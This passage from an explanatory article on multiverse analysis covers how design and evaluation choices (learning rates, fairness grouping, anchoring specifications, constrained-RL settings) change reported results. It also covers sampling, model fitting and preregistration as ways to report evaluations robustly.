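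Both optimizers used the same learning rate in each comparison, but a rate that suits one may not suit the other. Similarly, CRAX's default clip range held back PPO-Lagrangian but had no effect on FOCOPS. Bell and colleagues conclude that the choice of optimizer may matter little if the learning rate is appropriate.

The second case study tested the claim that networks trained on large batches of examples do worse on new data. It covered three kinds of network on three datasets, with batch sizes from 16 to 8,192. On two of the datasets, larger batches did not reduce accuracy as long as the learning rate rose with the batch size. On the third, no network learned anything that carried over to new images.

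The researchers excluded 124 of the 224 runs because training failed or didn't reach 99% accuracy on the training data. This rule was reasonable because it limited the comparison to fully trained networks, but they could also have varied it. They recommend varying the rule for when to stop training in any larger version of the analysis.

### Twenty-eight fairness scores for one model

A team can get a different score by training a different model or by changing only how it evaluates the same one. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) studied both kinds of change in *One Model Many Scores*. Their models predicted which low-income Americans had public health insurance. Nine design choices, such as which algorithm to use and how to group ages, gave 61,440 combinations.

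The researchers measured fairness between racial groups with the equalized odds difference. This is the larger of two gaps between groups: the largest difference in the share of insured people the model correctly identifies, and the largest difference in the share of uninsured people it wrongly labels as insured. A score of 0 is perfectly fair and 1 is completely unfair.

Simson and colleagues considered three evaluation choices, which gave 2 × 2 × 7 = 28 ways to score a model. They could compare every racial group separately or combine all minorities into one group, keep or drop small groups, and test on everyone or on one of six subsets, such as people in Los Angeles. They found that such choices can lead to "vastly different" scores for the same model.

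Combining groups can hide a problem. Suppose a model identifies 80% of insured people in the majority, 78% of the 900 insured people in one minority and 50% of the 100 in another. If the other gap is small, comparing the groups separately gives a score of 0.30. When the two minorities are combined, their average is 75.2% and the score falls to about 0.05. Publishing only the second score would make the model look fair, although it misses half of the insured people in the smallest group.

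Simson and colleagues call this fairness hacking. Publishing all 28 scores would prevent it, because the unfavorable ones would appear beside the favorable ones. A safety tester can create the same problem by averaging over many kinds of attack when only one usually succeeds.

### Anchoring in language models

Anchoring is the tendency to make estimates too close to a number one has just seen. Vaccaro used it to show how much freedom researchers have when they run behavioral experiments on language models. She combined nine models, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, which gave 2,430 specifications.

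Her index is 0 when the anchor has no effect and positive when it pulls estimates toward it. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ranged from strongly negative, meaning their estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could choose three models from different families and report consistent, human-like anchoring, or choose other specifications and report that language models aren't susceptible to it.

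Vaccaro offers this as an illustration and draws no conclusion about whether language models anchor. Some of the spread probably reflects real differences rather than arbitrary choices. The rule for outliers is a matter of judgment, but two models may differ in how strongly they anchor, and one model may anchor on some questions and not on others. In that case, it would be wrong to make a single claim about all language models.

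### A worked example with 108 combinations

Suppose a team wants to know whether method A is better than method B in constrained reinforcement learning. Both are Lagrangian methods, and the team varies five things:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Observations | default 16-direction lidar; sharper lidar that detects objects' edges |
| Obstacles | all; moving obstacles removed |
| Episode length | 500, 1,000 or 2,000 steps |
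| Cost limit | 15, 25 or 35 |
| Multiplier learning rate | low, medium or high |

This gives 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 108 combinations. With ten seeds each, the team needs 1,080 training runs per method. If only one method meets the cost limit, it wins the combination. If both meet it, the one with the higher reward wins, and if neither does, the one with the lower cost wins.

| Observations | Combinations | A wins | Share |
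|---|---|---|---|
| Sharper | 54 | 54 | 100% |
| Default | 54 | 16 | 30% |
| Both | 108 | 70 | 65% |

The team could truthfully report that A won in 65% of the combinations, but that figure doesn't describe any actual robot. A robot with the sharper sensor should always use A, and a robot with the default sensor should usually use B.

To check whether the sensor is responsible, the team can sort the 108 combinations into 54 pairs that differ only in the sensor. A wins with both sensors in 16 pairs. In the other 38 (70%), changing the sensor reverses the result, and A wins only with the sharper one. With the sharper sensor, A wins regardless of the other choices.

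The team should therefore claim that A beats B when the robot can detect the edges of objects and usually loses when it can't. It could then compare pairs within the default half to find out what the 16 wins have in common. It should also publish the size of each difference, because a count of wins doesn't show how large each lead was.

In *Pinpointing Pivot Points*, Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues (2026) turn this kind of comparison into a general method. For each choice, they group the combinations that differ only in that choice, measure how much the results vary within each group, and average over the groups. A team more worried about rare failures can take the largest variation instead.

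### Cutting the cost

Testing both methods in all 108 combinations takes 2,160 training runs. A PPO run on CRAX's Reacher Reach task took 13 minutes. At that speed, all the runs would take about 20 days on one machine, or more than six months on a simulator ten times slower.

Some choices can be varied without retraining. A team can rescore saved runs to compare an average cost with a quantile, or give the same language-model agent transcripts to several graders. Changing the cost limit takes more compute because a Lagrangian method trains the agent toward a specific limit.

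Another way to save time is to run only a sample of the combinations. Liu, Althoff and Heer (2023) found in *Approximation and Progressive Display of Multiverse Analyses* that running 20% of the combinations was enough, on average, to estimate how sensitive the results were to each choice. One of their methods goes through the options in turn so that the sample includes every option.

In the invented example, a 20% sample is about 22 of the 108 combinations, or 440 runs for both methods. If half of those combinations had the sharper sensor, A would win all 11, and about 3 of the 11 with the default sensor, so the main pattern would still be visible. But sampling is riskier if the team is looking for rare failures. If only one combination makes a robot dangerous, a random sample of 22 has an 80% chance of missing it.

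A team can also fit a statistical model to the results it has and use that model to predict the rest. Bell and colleagues did this because a learning rate can take any value in a range, so they couldn't test them all. Their model estimated the uncertainty of its predictions, and they chose each new batch of tests to reduce that uncertainty as much as possible. The whole project used 1,138 GPU hours and cost about $775.

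Rewolinski and colleagues warn that fitted models can be misleading. When they fitted linear regressions to two well-known multiverses, the models explained 82% of the variation in one and only 49% in the other. They also built a small example in which two choices mattered only in combination. Changing either one always moved accuracy by 5 percentage points, sometimes up and sometimes down, and the regression gave both an importance of zero. A team can avoid this problem by running every combination and comparing the results directly. If it has run only a sample, it may need a model, but it should test the model's predictions on held-out combinations.

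Programming errors add to the work of a multiverse analysis. Gu, Jun and Althoff (2023), in *Understanding and Supporting Debugging Workflows in Multiverse Analysis*, point out that five choices with four options each give 1,024 versions of an analysis. An error that affects only a few versions may not appear until hundreds have run. They built a tool that first runs a much smaller set of combinations, and found in a study with 13 analysts that it helped people find errors quickly. The tool can't find every mistake, since a program can finish without an error message and still be wrong.

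### Disputes over what to include

Steegen and colleagues concede that deciding which options are reasonable is subjective. But they argue that reporting a single analysis is more misleading, because it depends on similar judgments without showing readers the alternatives. Bell and colleagues add that critics can extend a published list of options and rerun the analysis.

Critics have rerun such analyses with different choices, but that doesn't always end the argument. Rohrer and colleagues describe a 2019 analysis of three datasets that found only a small association between teenagers' use of digital technology and their well-being. Other researchers disagreed with some of its choices, ran their own specification curve on the same data, and found a substantial negative association for girls who used social media. Readers can at least see that the two teams disagree partly about which technology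 and which teenagers to study.

That dispute also illustrates the more serious objection that a multiverse can mix different questions. Rohrer and colleagues cite a critique of a large multiverse in political science. Once the critic settled on one precise question, many of the original models were no longer justified, and those models had produced much of the variation.

*Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), a guide to multiverse analysis, separates two tests. An option is defensible if a researcher could justify using it alone. Two options are equivalent if a researcher could reasonably swap one for the other when answering the same question. A multiverse of defensible options that aren't equivalent may exaggerate how uncertain the answer is.

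Several choices in the 108 combinations fail the second test. A limit of 35 over 500 steps lets a robot be unsafe on 7% of its steps, while a limit of 15 over 2,000 steps allows only 0.75%. Those are different safety requirements, so the team should report them separately or adjust the limit to the episode length. The multiplier's learning rate is also a problem, because nobody would choose a rate that works badly. It would be better to tune each method within the same budget, which would leave 36 combinations.

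Counting every combination equally is also questionable, because the team can change the overall share by adding near-duplicates of an option. With three sharp sensors that all gave the same results and one default sensor, A would win 178 of 216 combinations, or 82%. With one sharp sensor and three like the default, it would win 102, or 47%. In both cases, A would win 100% of the combinations with a sharp sensor and 30% of those with a default-type sensor.

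Rewolinski and colleagues allow researchers to give more weight to more plausible options. This would help if, for example, 90% of real robots had the default sensor. The weights are a matter of judgment, though, so researchers should report the results for each sensor beside any weighted average.

A team could bias a multiverse analysis toward its own method by adding options that favor it or leaving out those that don't. Rohrer and colleagues point out that researchers might also omit the whole analysis if it didn't support their conclusion. They worry that the number of analyses can itself be persuasive, and that critics may find it impossible to examine hundreds of them. *Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses* (2025) proposes letting a wider group of researchers suggest the options. In a comparison of two safety methods, the developers of each could suggest settings where they expect their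 own method to perform better.

### Registering a multiverse

Listing the choices before seeing any results makes it harder to select them for their effect on the results. Short and colleagues recommend registering both the multiverse and the reasoning that led to it. Vaccaro suggests a rule for combining the results, which could be to take the average or the worst result. An average may be appropriate for a claim about typical performance, but the worst result matters more if a company claims that an agent is safe in every listed setting.

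Some combinations turn out to be unusable only after the team runs them. Liu, Althoff and Heer note that an analysis that looked reasonable beforehand may fail to produce a stable result. The plan can state how the team will recognize such failures and require it to list every combination it drops.

A single registered plan can't show whether other reasonable plans would have given the same answer. Bell and Kampman compare the possible analyses to a decision tree and write that conclusions from a preregistered study "remain limited to a single leaf". Suppose two teams each register one of the 108 combinations. One chooses the sharper sensor and finds that A is better, while the other chooses the default sensor and probably finds that B is better. Both teams have followed their plans honestly, but readers would see only contradictory results with many possible explanations.

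In *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research*, Cassee and Feldt (2025) reanalyzed a study that Cassee had worked on, about how automated testing affects the way programmers review each other's code. They identified nine choices that each had at least one equally defensible alternative, which gave 3,072 combinations. Only six reproduced the published results, and each of the nine choices could change the outcome. Preregistering the exact original analysis would have made the paper look more trustworthy without making its results any less sensitive to these choices.

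A team that can't run a full multiverse can use a small one to plan its main test. In the invented example, 22 combinations with three seeds each would take 132 runs across both methods and would probably show that the sensor matters most. The team could then register a larger test with new seeds and both sensors, and commit to reporting a separate result for each sensor.
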